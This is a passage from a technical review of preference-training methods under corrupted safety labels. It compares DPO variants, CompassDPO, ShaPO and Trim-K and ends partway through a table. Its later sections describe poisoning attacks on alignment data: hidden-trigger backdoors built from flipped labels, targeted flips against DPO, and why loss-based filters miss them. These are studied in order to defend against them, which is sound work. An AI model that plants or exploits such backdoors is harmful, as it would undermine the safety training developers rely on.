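Suppose a batch of ten pairs has margins of 2.5, 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5, −1 and −1.6. The table shows four of them, with τ and the caps treated as fixed during the step.

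| Margin | DPO weight | w | Weight after mixing | λ | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| −1.6 | 0.83 | 1 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |

Both stages can act as hard decisions at the extremes, although Liu and colleagues describe them as soft. The pair at −1.6 has w = 1, which amounts to flipping its label for that step. This happens in any batch of four or more if one margin is below −1 and at least 1 lower than all the others. The pair at −1 has λ = 1 and no influence. Even the pair at 0.5, which the model already orders as labelled, loses more than half its weight because its loss is high for this batch.

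Liu and colleagues tested the method on flipped safety labels and also ran it in the helpfulness comparison described above, where it reached a win rate of 81.3%, half a point above Dr. DPO and about three points above DPO. It scored 3.37 on the conversation test. The results table gives no margins of error, so the difference from Dr. DPO may be due to chance.

CompassDPO has five settings of its own: the length of the warm-up, the mixing budget, the loss threshold, and the upper and lower limits on the strength of the cap. Results were stable for mixing budgets from 0.05 to 0.4. Without a warm-up, the method could do worse than plain DPO. It added no measurable time for a 3-billion-parameter model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it added 12 seconds to a 47-minute run, which is within the variation between runs. Very small batches may make its thresholds unreliable.

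### ShaPO: changing parameters instead of labels

ShaPO, from Yang and colleagues, aims for a model whose preferences stay stable when its weights change slightly. It doesn't try to judge labels. A simple classifier first identifies the 1% of neurons most closely linked to safe and unsafe responses. Every fifth training step, the method finds a small change to those neurons that raises the loss about as much as possible, and calculates the gradient at the changed weights. The developer sets the size of the change, the share of neurons and how often the change is made. Yang and colleagues also built a version that uses soft labels from a reward model.

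The method is much slower than the others. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 89 minutes instead of 46, or 99 minutes with the reward model.

Much of ShaPO's benefit may also come from the loss it is combined with. Adding ShaPO to plain DPO left this model's harmful-response rate almost unchanged on the test prompts of its training dataset, where it went from 26.6% to 27.3%. On four other benchmarks, the average fell from 28.8% to 26.3%. Dr. DPO without ShaPO had a rate of 4.4% on the same test prompts.

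### Hard pairs and wrong pairs

A pair can have a high loss because its label is wrong, or because its label is right and the model hasn't learnt the case yet. All the methods that adjust pairs by their margin treat both kinds of pair alike, unless the pairs' features or the raters' records differ.

Suppose a user asks for a stronger bathroom cleaner. One response gives a recipe that releases a poisonous gas, and the other explains why not to mix the products. The label correctly favours the warning. But the model has learned from thousands of ordinary household questions to score direct answers higher, so the margin is −3. The table shows how much weight the correct label keeps.

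| Method | Weight of the correct label at a margin of −3 |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 |
| FA-DPO or RE-PO, with a flip probability of 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, if σ(s) averages 0.8 in the batch | 0.06 |
| CompassDPO, if this is the pair that it reverses | −0.05 |

Plain DPO would take a large step towards the warning. Dr. DPO takes a step about a seventeenth as large, and CompassDPO moves slightly towards the poisonous recipe.

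Such a pair can regain its weight if the dataset contains enough similar examples. Correct labels on an unusual danger are consistent with one another, whereas randomly flipped labels conflict with those on similar pairs. If a few hundred pairs show the same danger, their small gradients add up, the margins rise, and the weights recover. Three pairs are too few for this to happen. This matters in safety training, where the most serious cases are often the rarest.

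Published evidence on which kind of pair these methods suppress is limited and conflicting. During training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, CompassDPO mixed the reversed loss into 1,469 pairs. Liu and colleagues scored these pairs with a separate reward model, which ranked the rejected response higher in 1,328 (90%). This suggests that most of the labels were doubtful, but a reward model may also misjudge unusual cases. The analysis doesn't give the corresponding share for the pairs that CompassDPO left alone, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

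Liu and colleagues also tried removing the high-loss pairs from each batch instead of capping them. The harmful-response rate fell slightly further, but the model did worse on tests of knowledge and conversation and refused more harmless requests. Some of the removed pairs must have been useful, perhaps including those that showed when a refusal was unnecessary. Even with the caps, CompassDPO refused more harmless requests than plain DPO, though fewer than Dr. DPO. This could be because the model failed to learn some exceptions to the safety preference, or because it learned the preference more strongly in general.

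The most direct evidence comes from the ROPO test with known flips, in which about two-thirds of the highest-loss pairs under plain DPO had unflipped labels. If those labels were correct, the pairs had high loss because they were hard.

However, hard pairs aren't always worth keeping. *RE-PO* cites Selective DPO, a 2025 method that drops examples too difficult for the model's capacity, whether or not their labels are correct. A rare safety case could be too difficult, but dropping it would leave the model unprepared for that danger.

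None of these experiments measures results on rare safety cases separately. A suitable test would flip the labels of some common pairs, add a small set of expert-checked pairs on unusual dangers, and compare the weights each method gives the two groups. Developers can also protect expert-checked pairs by setting their flip probability to zero in FA-DPO or RE-PO, which gives them their full DPO weight. CompassDPO could leave such pairs out of both stages. Developers can check the lowest-weighted of the remaining pairs subject by subject, as with pairs that an automatic filter flags.

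## How many random flips safety training tolerates

In theory, safety training gets gradually worse as random flips approach 50%, and more data makes up for the loss. But developers have limited data, and they can't use the theory to predict how many extra harmful responses a given flip rate will cause.

### Flipping safety labels on purpose

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *wDPO*, an earlier version of the CompassDPO paper that used a different name for the same method. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with no previous safety training, on 26,874 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a small edition of PKU-SafeRLHF. They flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the training labels at random and left the test data unchanged.

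Each trained model then answered 798 different test prompts, and a safety classifier called MD-Judge marked every response as safe or unsafe. Before preference training, the model's harmful-response rate was 73.31%. The safety gain is the drop from that rate, and the last three columns show how much of each method's own gain remains when labels are flipped.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Gain kept at 10% | At 20% | At 30% |
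|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.14% | 60.78% | 66.29% | 69.05% | 77% | 43% | 26% |
| IPO | 61.65% | 62.53% | 65.91% | 68.80% | 92% | 63% | 39% |
| cDPO | 60.28% | 66.17% | 67.04% | 71.30% | 55% | 48% | 15% |
| rDPO | 57.77% | 59.02% | 60.90% | 65.65% | 92% | 80% | 49% |
| Dr. DPO | 17.04% | 19.92% | 24.56% | 31.95% | 95% | 87% | 74% |
| CompassDPO | 13.03% | 17.04% | 18.92% | 22.06% | 93% | 90% | 85% |

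Plain DPO loses most of its safety benefit when 30% of labels are flipped. The untrained model gave 585 harmful responses to the 798 prompts. Training on the original labels reduced this to 456, but training with the flips reduced it only to 551.

Slower learning should account for some of this loss. At the start of training, all margins are zero and all pairs have the same weight, so flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 2ε. If the safety gain were proportional to how far training moves the model, plain DPO would keep 80, 60 and 40% of it. The observed shares are 77, 43 and 26%. With 798 prompts, each observed share has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the shortfall from the predicted shares could easily be due to chance.

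The training was also short. Yang and colleagues report identical DPO results for this model and used batches of 128 pairs, which means about 210 updates in one pass through the data. With longer training, the model trained on flipped data might catch up, since most labels are still right, or it might memorise the flips. Liu and colleagues ran plain DPO for three passes to study its gradients. Fewer than 30% of the pairs came to supply more than half of the total squared gradient, and progress on validation pairs stalled or reversed. They don't report a harmful-response rate for that run, but it suggests that more training alone wouldn't have fixed plain DPO.

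Dr. DPO and CompassDPO do far better, and both have lower harmful-response rates with 30% of labels flipped than plain DPO has with none flipped. But Dr. DPO already leads plain DPO by 40 points with no added flips, so resistance to them explains little of its lead. By their formulas, the Dr. DPO and plain DPO losses have the same gradient whenever all the margins in a batch are equal, so the lead must come from Dr. DPO giving less weight to high-loss pairs. Those pairs could be ones already mislabeled in the dataset or hard ones that a small model can't learn.

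### A second judge

Liu and colleagues also ran Nemotron Safety Guard, an NVIDIA classifier, on the same responses. It flagged 26.94% of the untrained model's responses as unsafe, just over a third of MD-Judge's figure.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.17% | 17.42% | 23.93% | 25.19% |
| IPO | 22.68% | 23.81% | 23.18% | 24.68% |
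| cDPO | 16.92% | 23.18% | 20.18% | 22.68% |
| rDPO | 23.43% | 20.55% | 21.43% | 22.43% |
| Dr. DPO | 4.14% | 7.52% | 7.77% | 6.39% |
| CompassDPO | 3.01% | 3.63% | 4.89% | 4.14% |

By this judge's ratings, plain DPO is slightly safer with 10% of the labels flipped than with none, and rDPO is safer at every flip rate than with no flips. Neither improvement makes sense as an effect of the flips, and both are small enough to be sampling error, since a difference between two rates in this range has a standard error of about two points.

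The judges also rank cDPO differently. At a flip rate of 30%, MD-Judge ranks it last, while Nemotron ranks plain DPO last. Both judges score Dr. DPO and CompassDPO far ahead of the other four methods at every flip rate. Those four end within a few points of each other under both judges, so the data doesn't support a much finer ranking.

### How much chance there is in these figures

Randomness in training adds to the uncertainty from sampling error in the prompts. Two runs with the same settings can produce different models because the order of the data and the choice of which labels to flip are both random. Liu and colleagues report five repeated runs for their timing measurements but none for the flip experiment.

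A comparison with the ShaPO paper suggests how much this could matter. Yang and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same members, trained Pythia-2.8B on the same unflipped dataset with the same stated learning rate, β and β′. Their results for DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO match the earlier ones to the last digit, so the two papers probably share those runs. For Dr. DPO, however, the MD-Judge figure is 29.95% instead of 17.04%, and the Nemotron figure is 18.17% instead of 4.14%.

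That 13-point gap on unflipped data is nearly as large as Dr. DPO's 15-point rise from 30% flips. If 29.95% were the right starting point, Dr. DPO would have kept 95% of its gain at that flip rate, not 74%. The gap may come from an unreported change in the set-up, in which case it would be weak evidence of how much results vary by chance.

If the 13-point gap between the two results does come from chance, it suggests a standard deviation of roughly 9 points between runs. Even with five runs per method, the difference between two methods' averages would then have a standard error of nearly 6 points. DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO differ by at most about 7 points at any one flip rate. Two runs give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation, but using it is better than assuming there is no variation.

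### Conservative DPO falls behind

Liu and colleagues report that both cDPO and rDPO slow the collapse that flipped labels cause in plain DPO. MD-Judge's ratings support this for rDPO, which kept 80% of its safety gain when 20% of labels were flipped. It did so even though its assumed flip rate may not have matched the true one, since the team used the settings recommended in the original papers.

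The claim holds for cDPO only in the narrow sense that its harmful-response rate rose slightly less than plain DPO's between 0 and 30% flips, by 11.0 points compared with 11.9. cDPO's rate was higher at both ends of that range, and at 30% flips it reached 71.3%, only two points below the untrained model. The final gap between cDPO and plain DPO is about two points, or one standard error, so the flip experiment alone doesn't show that smoothing does harm.

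The results on unflipped labels are stronger evidence against it. The next table gives the harmful-response rates that MD-Judge measured for all four models the team trained.

| Method, no added flips | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.31% | 66.79% | 67.54% | 32.21% |
| DPO | 57.14% | 11.28% | 26.57% | 20.55% |
| cDPO | 60.28% | 25.44% | 37.94% | 31.83% |
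| rDPO | 57.77% | 4.14% | 6.64% | 4.51% |
| Dr. DPO | 17.04% | 2.38% | 4.39% | 2.01% |
| CompassDPO | 13.03% | 1.63% | 4.51% | 1.63% |

Conservative DPO does worse than plain DPO on every model, and it barely helps on Qwen2.5-7B. The Nemotron results show the same ordering for the three larger models. On Llama-3-8B, the 11-point gap is about five times the standard error from the prompts.

On the larger models, the order of cDPO, DPO and rDPO matches how heavily each loss weights the training pairs. Compared with plain DPO, cDPO's smoothing lowers every pair's weight and rDPO's correction raises it. Every method used the same learning rate, β and number of passes, so a loss with higher weights changes the model more. The low rates for rDPO may therefore have little to do with correcting label errors, and a higher learning rate for plain DPO might have closed part of the gap.

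### Flips that come early

All the flips so far were spread evenly through training. CompassDPO leaves its label correction off for the first 30% of the run, so Liu and colleagues also tried putting the flipped pairs into that period. At a flip rate of 30%, every label in that period would be wrong, and the model would begin by learning to prefer the more harmful response.

CompassDPO still clearly outperformed plain DPO on the same data when the flips came early, but early flips did more damage than scattered ones, especially at the higher rates. So if one careless rater's work arrives as a block, the developer should shuffle it into the rest before training.

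### Why win rate is not safety

Most flip experiments report a win rate. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini picks the safer of the model's response and the dataset's chosen response. The win rate therefore measures safety only relative to the chosen response, which may itself be harmful. A model can win by giving vague instructions for a crime when the dataset's response gives detailed ones.

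Llama-3.2-3B had nearly the same win rate after plain DPO (73.7%) as after cDPO (72.9%), but MD-Judge classified 11% of responses as harmful after plain DPO and 25% after cDPO. A developer who looked only at the win rate would have missed more than a hundred extra harmful responses to the 798 prompts.

Flips can also look less damaging when measured by win rate than by MD-Judge. Pythia-2.8B's win rate was 40.2% before training, 44.2% after plain DPO on the original labels and 43.2% with 20% of labels flipped. With those flips, DPO kept about three-quarters of its win-rate improvement but only 43% of its safety gain on MD-Judge.

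Yang and colleagues tested flip rates of up to 40% on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B, but they report only win rates, as curves on a graph. Plain DPO's win rate fell markedly as flips increased. The version of ShaPO that trains on the preference labels kept a higher win rate than DPO, and the version that uses a separate reward model had the highest win rate at every flip rate.

The reward-model version has an advantage that makes its curve a poor measure of tolerance. Its training target for a pair is

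t = σ(β_r [R(chosen) − R(rejected)]),

where R is the reward model's score and β_r sets how sharply the target responds to a gap in scores. The method uses t as a soft label.

Flipping the label swaps the two responses, which changes t to 1 − t and the trained model's probability that the chosen response is better from p to 1 − p. The two terms of the soft-label loss change places, so their sum stays the same. By this formula, the method doesn't use the preference label at all, so random flips can't affect it. Its information about safety comes from a reward model that another team trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yang and colleagues present this separation from the corrupted labels as a strength, which it is if a developer has a good reward model. But because the training ignores the preference labels, the result doesn't show how many flips a model can tolerate when it does learn from them.

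### The 2024 curve

The best-replicated flip experiment, by Gao and colleagues, is older and covers summaries and helpful dialogue rather than safety. It used 5 to 10 random seeds per setting. A small starting model wrote eight responses to each prompt, grouped into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter reward model picked the better response in each pair, and the team then added errors to these labels at rates of up to 50%.

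Below a 30% error rate, each additional 10 percentage points of label errors lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30. Training still helped at an error rate of 45%, with a win rate above 50%, but completely random labels made the model slightly worse than the starting model.

This shape arises partly because raising the flip rate from 0 to 10% removes a fifth of the average signal, while raising it from 40 to 50% removes all that is left. Win rate also has a ceiling, so a model whose responses are much better than the starting model's can lose some of its lead and still win most comparisons.

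This curve doesn't show that safety training tolerates 30% flips. The same reward model supplied the correct labels and judged the results, so any dangerous answer it scored highly counted as a success. A slightly worse summary also does little harm, but in safety testing the number of failures matters. A model that beats its predecessor on 80% of prompts may still help with a crime on many of them.

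### Zero added flips is not zero noise

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, no added errors meant perfect agreement with the judge. PKU-SafeRLHF-30K contains labels from people, some of which were wrong before anyone flipped them. Let ε₀ be the share that was already wrong and f the share that the experimenter flips at random. A label ends up wrong if it was wrong and stayed as it was, or if it was right and the experimenter flipped it:

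ε = ε₀(1 − f) + (1 − ε₀)f = ε₀ + f − 2ε₀f.

If 15% of the labels are already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels makes 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 29% of them wrong. The total is less than 35% because some of the flips correct a wrong label. The table also includes an existing error rate of 21%, implied by how often the raters in *Safe RLHF* agreed about safety.

| Already wrong | Flip 10% | Flip 20% | Flip 30% | Flip 40% |
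|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 15% | 22% | 29% | 36% | 43% |
| 21% | 27% | 33% | 38% | 44% |

Developers who use the published results should therefore account for errors already in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. If an audit finds that 20% of a company's safety labels are wrong, and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K had a similar error rate to begin with, the company's data resembles the column with no added flips. The column for 20% flips, where plain DPO keeps 43% of its safety gain, would apply only if another 20% of the company's labels were flipped on top of the existing errors.

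Existing noise may also help explain why plain DPO declined sooner in the 2026 experiment than in the 2024 one. With 21% of labels already wrong, randomly flipping 20 or 30% of all labels brings the share of wrong labels to 33 or 38%, which is closer to the steep part of the 2024 curve. The experiments differ in so many other ways that this can only be a partial explanation.

The formula can be rearranged to give

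1 − 2ε = (1 − 2ε₀)(1 − 2f).

Added flips therefore weaken the average signal by the same proportion however noisy the data was before, but noisier data has less signal to begin with. By the earlier measure of information, (1 − 2ε)² per pair, 26,874 pairs with 15% wrong labels carry about as much information as 13,200 clean ones. Flipping a random 20% of the labels reduces that to about 4,700.

All this assumes the existing errors are random. If raters shared a mistake that made 80% of the labels on one subject wrong, flipping 20% of the labels at random would reduce that to 68%. The added noise would weaken what the model learns from the shared mistake as well as what it learns from correct labels.

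Besides wrong labels, this dataset probably contains many pairs in which both responses are unsafe, as does the larger edition that Kumar and colleagues audited. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the chosen responses, the share of its responses that MD-Judge rated harmful rose from 32% to 71%, which is further evidence of such pairs. When both responses are unsafe, neither the correct label nor the flipped one teaches the model to decline. The flip experiment may therefore understate how much damage flips do in a dataset where every pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer.

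### Reward models

*SAFER* (2025) tests the effect of randomly flipping 0.5 to 5% of labels when training a separate reward model. With 5% flipped, a 1-billion-parameter reward model had a safety score of 92.8, compared with 92.6 on unmodified data. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 93.9 with the flips and 94.6 without them.

Scores on general chat fell more, from about 90 to about 84 in both models. The paper calls the change in both measures minimal, which seems too generous for the chat scores. These figures measure how well a reward model ranks responses. A language model trained against it may do better or worse, because reinforcement learning can push the language model toward responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

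*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* goes further by using its reward models to train language models, which it then tests on three safety benchmarks. But its labels describe single responses, so its error rates don't apply directly to pairs. If each label is independently wrong 20% of the time, the preference between a harmful and a harmless response flips only when both labels are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. In another 32% of cases, one label is wrong and both responses get the same label.

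### Larger models and needless refusals

Harmful-response rates under random flips seem to be available only for Pythia-2.8B, which is a poor stand-in for larger or newer models. Plain DPO on unflipped labels lowered the harmful-response rate by 16 points for Pythia-2.8B and by 56 points for Llama-3.2-3B. A model that learns refusals as easily as Llama might reach a low rate even from a much weaker signal, and so tolerate more flips. But a larger model can also memorise more of the flipped pairs, which might make it tolerate fewer.

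Testing stronger models will take more prompts. Llama-3.2-3B trained with CompassDPO gave 13 harmful responses out of 798 (1.63%). If flips doubled that to 26, the difference would be only about two standard errors. Some other benchmarks are even smaller, and the version of HarmBench that both teams used has just 200 prompts.

Researchers need to measure needless refusals as well as harmful responses. A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful response, so it would appear to keep all of its safety gain at any flip rate. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and every preference-trained version refused a large share. They did not run this test on models trained with added flips. Random flips might reduce needless refusals, because they weaken the general preference for caution. If so, part of what the more robust methods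 preserve could be excessive caution.

Some evidence suggests that changing the labels can affect refusals of harmless prompts without affecting refusals of toxic ones. Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on the same 443 pairs with labels from two sources and repeated the comparison with five seeds. Switching from a judge model's labels to labels shared across each prompt lowered refusals of harmless prompts by 5.1 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5). Refusals of toxic prompts changed by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. They didn't flip any labels at random, but a flip experiment that counted only harmful responses would miss a change like this.

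## How few targeted flips do damage, and what limits them

Suppose that 1,000 labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs are wrong, a flip rate of 1%. If the flips are scattered at random, a subject with 2,000 pairs contains about 20 of them, which has almost no effect on training. If all 1,000 fall within that subject, the overall flip rate is still 1%, but half of the subject's labels are wrong, and together they no longer show which response is better.

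The difference is also hard to see in average test accuracy. Suppose a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly on a test set of 1,000 pairs, 20 of them on that subject. If its accuracy on the subject drops to 50%, its overall accuracy drops only to 89.2%, a change of less than one standard error. A test set drawn from the same labels is even less useful, because half of its labels on the subject are wrong and every model would score about 50% there.

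### Flips with a hidden trigger

The best-known experiments on targeted flips use a trigger, a secret string that switches on harmful behaviour when it appears in a prompt. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest rater in Anthropic's harmlessness data, which has about 42,500 pairs. They trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the altered data, then measured how often each model gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. These are the results for the smaller model.

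| Share of pairs altered | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With only 0.5% of the pairs flipped, or 212 pairs, the reward model scored the worse response higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall at any share of flipped pairs, so a normal test would not have detected the problem. The larger model gave similar results.

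So few flipped pairs are enough because no clean pair contains the trigger, a secret string. Every label for prompts with the trigger is therefore wrong, with no correct labels to offset them. The flip rate is 0.5% across the dataset but 100% among those prompts.

Corrupting the language model required altering more pairs than corrupting the reward model did. When Rando and Tramèr used the reward models for reinforcement learning, the trigger reliably produced harmful responses only once about 5% of the pairs were altered. The language model writes its own responses during reinforcement learning, so it learns the harmful behaviour only if it happens to produce harmful text and the reward model scores that text highly. Altering 3% of the pairs was enough if training ran for two passes instead of one, or if the altered pairs all concerned one harmful topic. In the single-topic case, the effect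 was largely limited to that topic.

These results assume that nobody checks the labels for deliberate errors and that the same prompts are used for both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Both assumptions put the developer at a disadvantage, and both held for Anthropic's 2022 procedure, as the paper describes it. The two model sizes tested became vulnerable at about the same share of flipped labels, but both are small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

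### A lower threshold for DPO

With DPO, a flipped label affects the language model directly. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests with DPO on three models of about 7 billion parameters. Their paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, reported harmful effects from altering 0.5% of the data. They compared altered pairs drawn at random with pairs chosen for their expected effect. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of responses to 200 prompts from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for Llama 2 when the trigger was present.

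| Share of pairs altered | Random pairs, 2 passes | Chosen pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Chosen pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The 0.5% figure depends on long training. After two passes, the rating with targeted flips was 2.09, barely above the 1.99 with random flips. After five passes it reached 3.42, about the same as with 4% of pairs flipped at random. By the paper's other measure, a reward model trained on clean data, targeted flips of 0.5% of pairs had a somewhat weaker effect than random flips of 4%.

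When the pairs were chosen at random, DPO needed 4 to 5%, much like the pipeline with a reward model, so the lower threshold comes from the choice of pairs. That choice relied on a model already trained on the clean version of the same dataset, which an ordinary rater would not have. It also didn't carry over well between models. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, although those two shared 22% of their top 0.5%.

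The effect of targeted flips grew with the number of training passes and shrank as β rose. Gao and colleagues found that raising β generally didn't help against random errors, so raising it to protect against targeted flips may mean the model learns less from the honest labels.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical bounds on how many new pairs an attacker must add, without flipping existing labels, to push training to a chosen model. The results suggest that DPO stays closer to the reference model than the reward-model approach does when the attacker's target is far from the reference model. This is a reason not to treat DPO as the more fragile method in every setting, though it doesn't directly contradict the experiments, where the attacker has different powers.

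### Flips without a trigger

Without a trigger, an attack needed far more flips to do damage. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping a targeted 25% of labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. In this dataset, 25% is more than 10,000 labels, and they call an attack of that size impractical.

Since labels with 50% random flips carry no information, flipping the chosen quarter seems to have cancelled the safety training, not reversed it. This would happen if that quarter of the pairs supplied half of the total gradient towards safer responses, because flipping them would bring the total to zero.

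The 25% figure applies to making a model more harmful in general, not to the example of the 2,000-pair subject, where honest labels on other subjects offer only indirect protection. Neither set of main experiments covers that case, because the single-topic test used a trigger and the other test, which had no trigger, wasn't limited to one topic. A developer therefore can't infer from that figure that a rare but dangerous subject is safe from a few hundred flips.

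### Why loss-based filters miss them

Filters that flag high-loss pairs rely on flipped labels conflicting with the labels of similar pairs, but targeted flips can agree with one another. A model that learns their shared pattern fits them easily, so their loss falls.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested several filters on data with 5% of pairs altered. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the flips, whether random or targeted. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of one kind of targeted flip but few of the others. Filters based on unusual gradients or activations did no better. These filters came mostly from research on image classifiers, where altered examples tend to stand out more.

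### Trim-K: limiting what any flip can do

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a different defence, which removes the pairs on which a flip could do the most harm, whether or not anyone has flipped them. The developer has to supply K, an upper limit on the number of flipped labels.

The method, Trim-K, relies on a property of log-linear models, the simplified class with fixed features that the theory of rDPO also assumes. Write ψ(x, y) for the list of features of response y to prompt x, and let

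v = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)

be the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The DPO gradient for the pair is then −βσ(−s)v, where s is the margin. Flipping the label turns v into −v and s into −s, so the gradient becomes +βσ(s)v. The change is

βσ(s)v + βσ(−s)v = βv,

because σ(s) and σ(−s) always add up to one. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. In the earlier spyware example, the two weights were 0.12 and 0.88.

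The size of this shift is the pair's impact score:

q = β ‖ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)‖,

which is β times the distance between the two responses' features. Swapping the responses doesn't change the distance, so the developer can calculate every score before training, and an attacker can't disguise a pair by flipping its label. Trim-K sorts the pairs by score, removes the K highest and runs ordinary DPO on the rest.

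A softer version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those K pairs but gives them less weight. The pair ranked r gets the weight exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), where τ is a setting, and pairs outside the top K keep a weight of 1. The main experiment uses K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, which gives the top pair a weight of 0.09 and the pair in the middle of the group a weight of 0.30. A very small τ gives Trim-K, and a very large one gives plain DPO.

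### What the bound guarantees

Let N be the number of pairs, Q the sum of the K removed scores, and q* the highest score that remains. For any set of up to K flips, the gradient that Trim-K follows differs from the gradient of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

(Q + Kq*) / N + Kq* / (N − K).

The first part is the bias from trimming, because removing pairs changes what the model learns even if every label is right. The second part limits the effect of flips among the remaining pairs. An attacker who avoids the removed pairs can still flip K labels, but each flip shifts the total by at most q*.

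Suppose N is 100,000, K is 1,000, the removed scores average 0.12, and the highest remaining score is 0.10. The trimming bias is then at most 0.0022 and the surviving effect at most 0.0010, for a total of at most 0.0032.

By the same reasoning, K flips can shift the average gradient of plain DPO, which has no trimming bias, by at most Q/N, or 0.0012 here. This limit is lower than the one for Trim-K whatever the scores, because the Trim-K limit is Q/N plus two positive terms. The formula therefore doesn't prove that trimming helps. Trimming can still do better in practice if its real bias is well below the limit, and Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't show which method is better.

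Dividing the gradient bound by μ, the curvature of the loss, gives a limit on how far the trained weights can move from those of clean DPO, however long training lasts. The curvature measures how strongly the loss pulls the weights back after a disturbance. The limit holds only if the weights stay within a fixed distance of the reference model, and it is loose if μ is very small, which it may be. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² for moving away from the reference weights raises the curvature to μ + λ, but it also adds bias because it makes it harder for the model to learn the honest labels.

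### Tests of Trim-K

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. The trained models only ranked existing responses, using 384 features from a small text-embedding model.

The table shows how far each model ended up from one trained by plain DPO on clean labels, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. In the third column of results, the flipped pairs were the ones with the highest impact scores. In the last column, the flips were chosen to push training towards a particular unwanted model.

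| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on highest scores | Flips aimed at an unwanted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
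| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Robust DPO was by far the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones. With ε set to 0.3, it multiplies the average signal by 2.5 to make up for flips that cancel out. Targeted flips don't cancel out, so the correction amplifies them. Dr. DPO gives less weight to high-loss pairs, which can be the correctly labelled ones once the model has learnt the false pattern.

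Trim-K did very well when the flips fell on the highest scores because it removed every flipped pair, which makes this an ideal test for it. The remaining gap of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, and Trim-K had the same result on clean data at the same K.

Trim-K without the penalty did worse against targeted flips than no defence. It removed 42% of the flipped pairs, while random removal would have caught 30%. This lowered the flip rate only from 30% to about 25%, and it also removed nearly 28,000 correctly labelled pairs. Adding the penalty reduced the distance to 0.118, but plain DPO with the same penalty reached 0.130, so more than 90% of the improvement over undefended DPO came from the penalty.

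Yang and colleagues found that removing the highest-scoring pairs worked better against targeted flips than removing the same number at random, which gave worse results in all ten trials, by 0.009 on average. With random flips or clean labels, random removal was slightly better.

Under the targeted flips, WDPO and KLDPO were closer to clean DPO than any version of Trim-K, at 0.103 and 0.107. Both methods were designed for training data that differs from the data the model is used on. They were already at about 0.09 with no flips and hardly changed in any test. A model that learnt nothing from the labels would be just as stable, so stability alone doesn't show that a method is a good defence.

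The defence did not help against smaller attacks, which matter more in practice. These results are for targeted flips on 6,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They use a simpler version of the distance measure, so the values can't be compared with those above.

| Share flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
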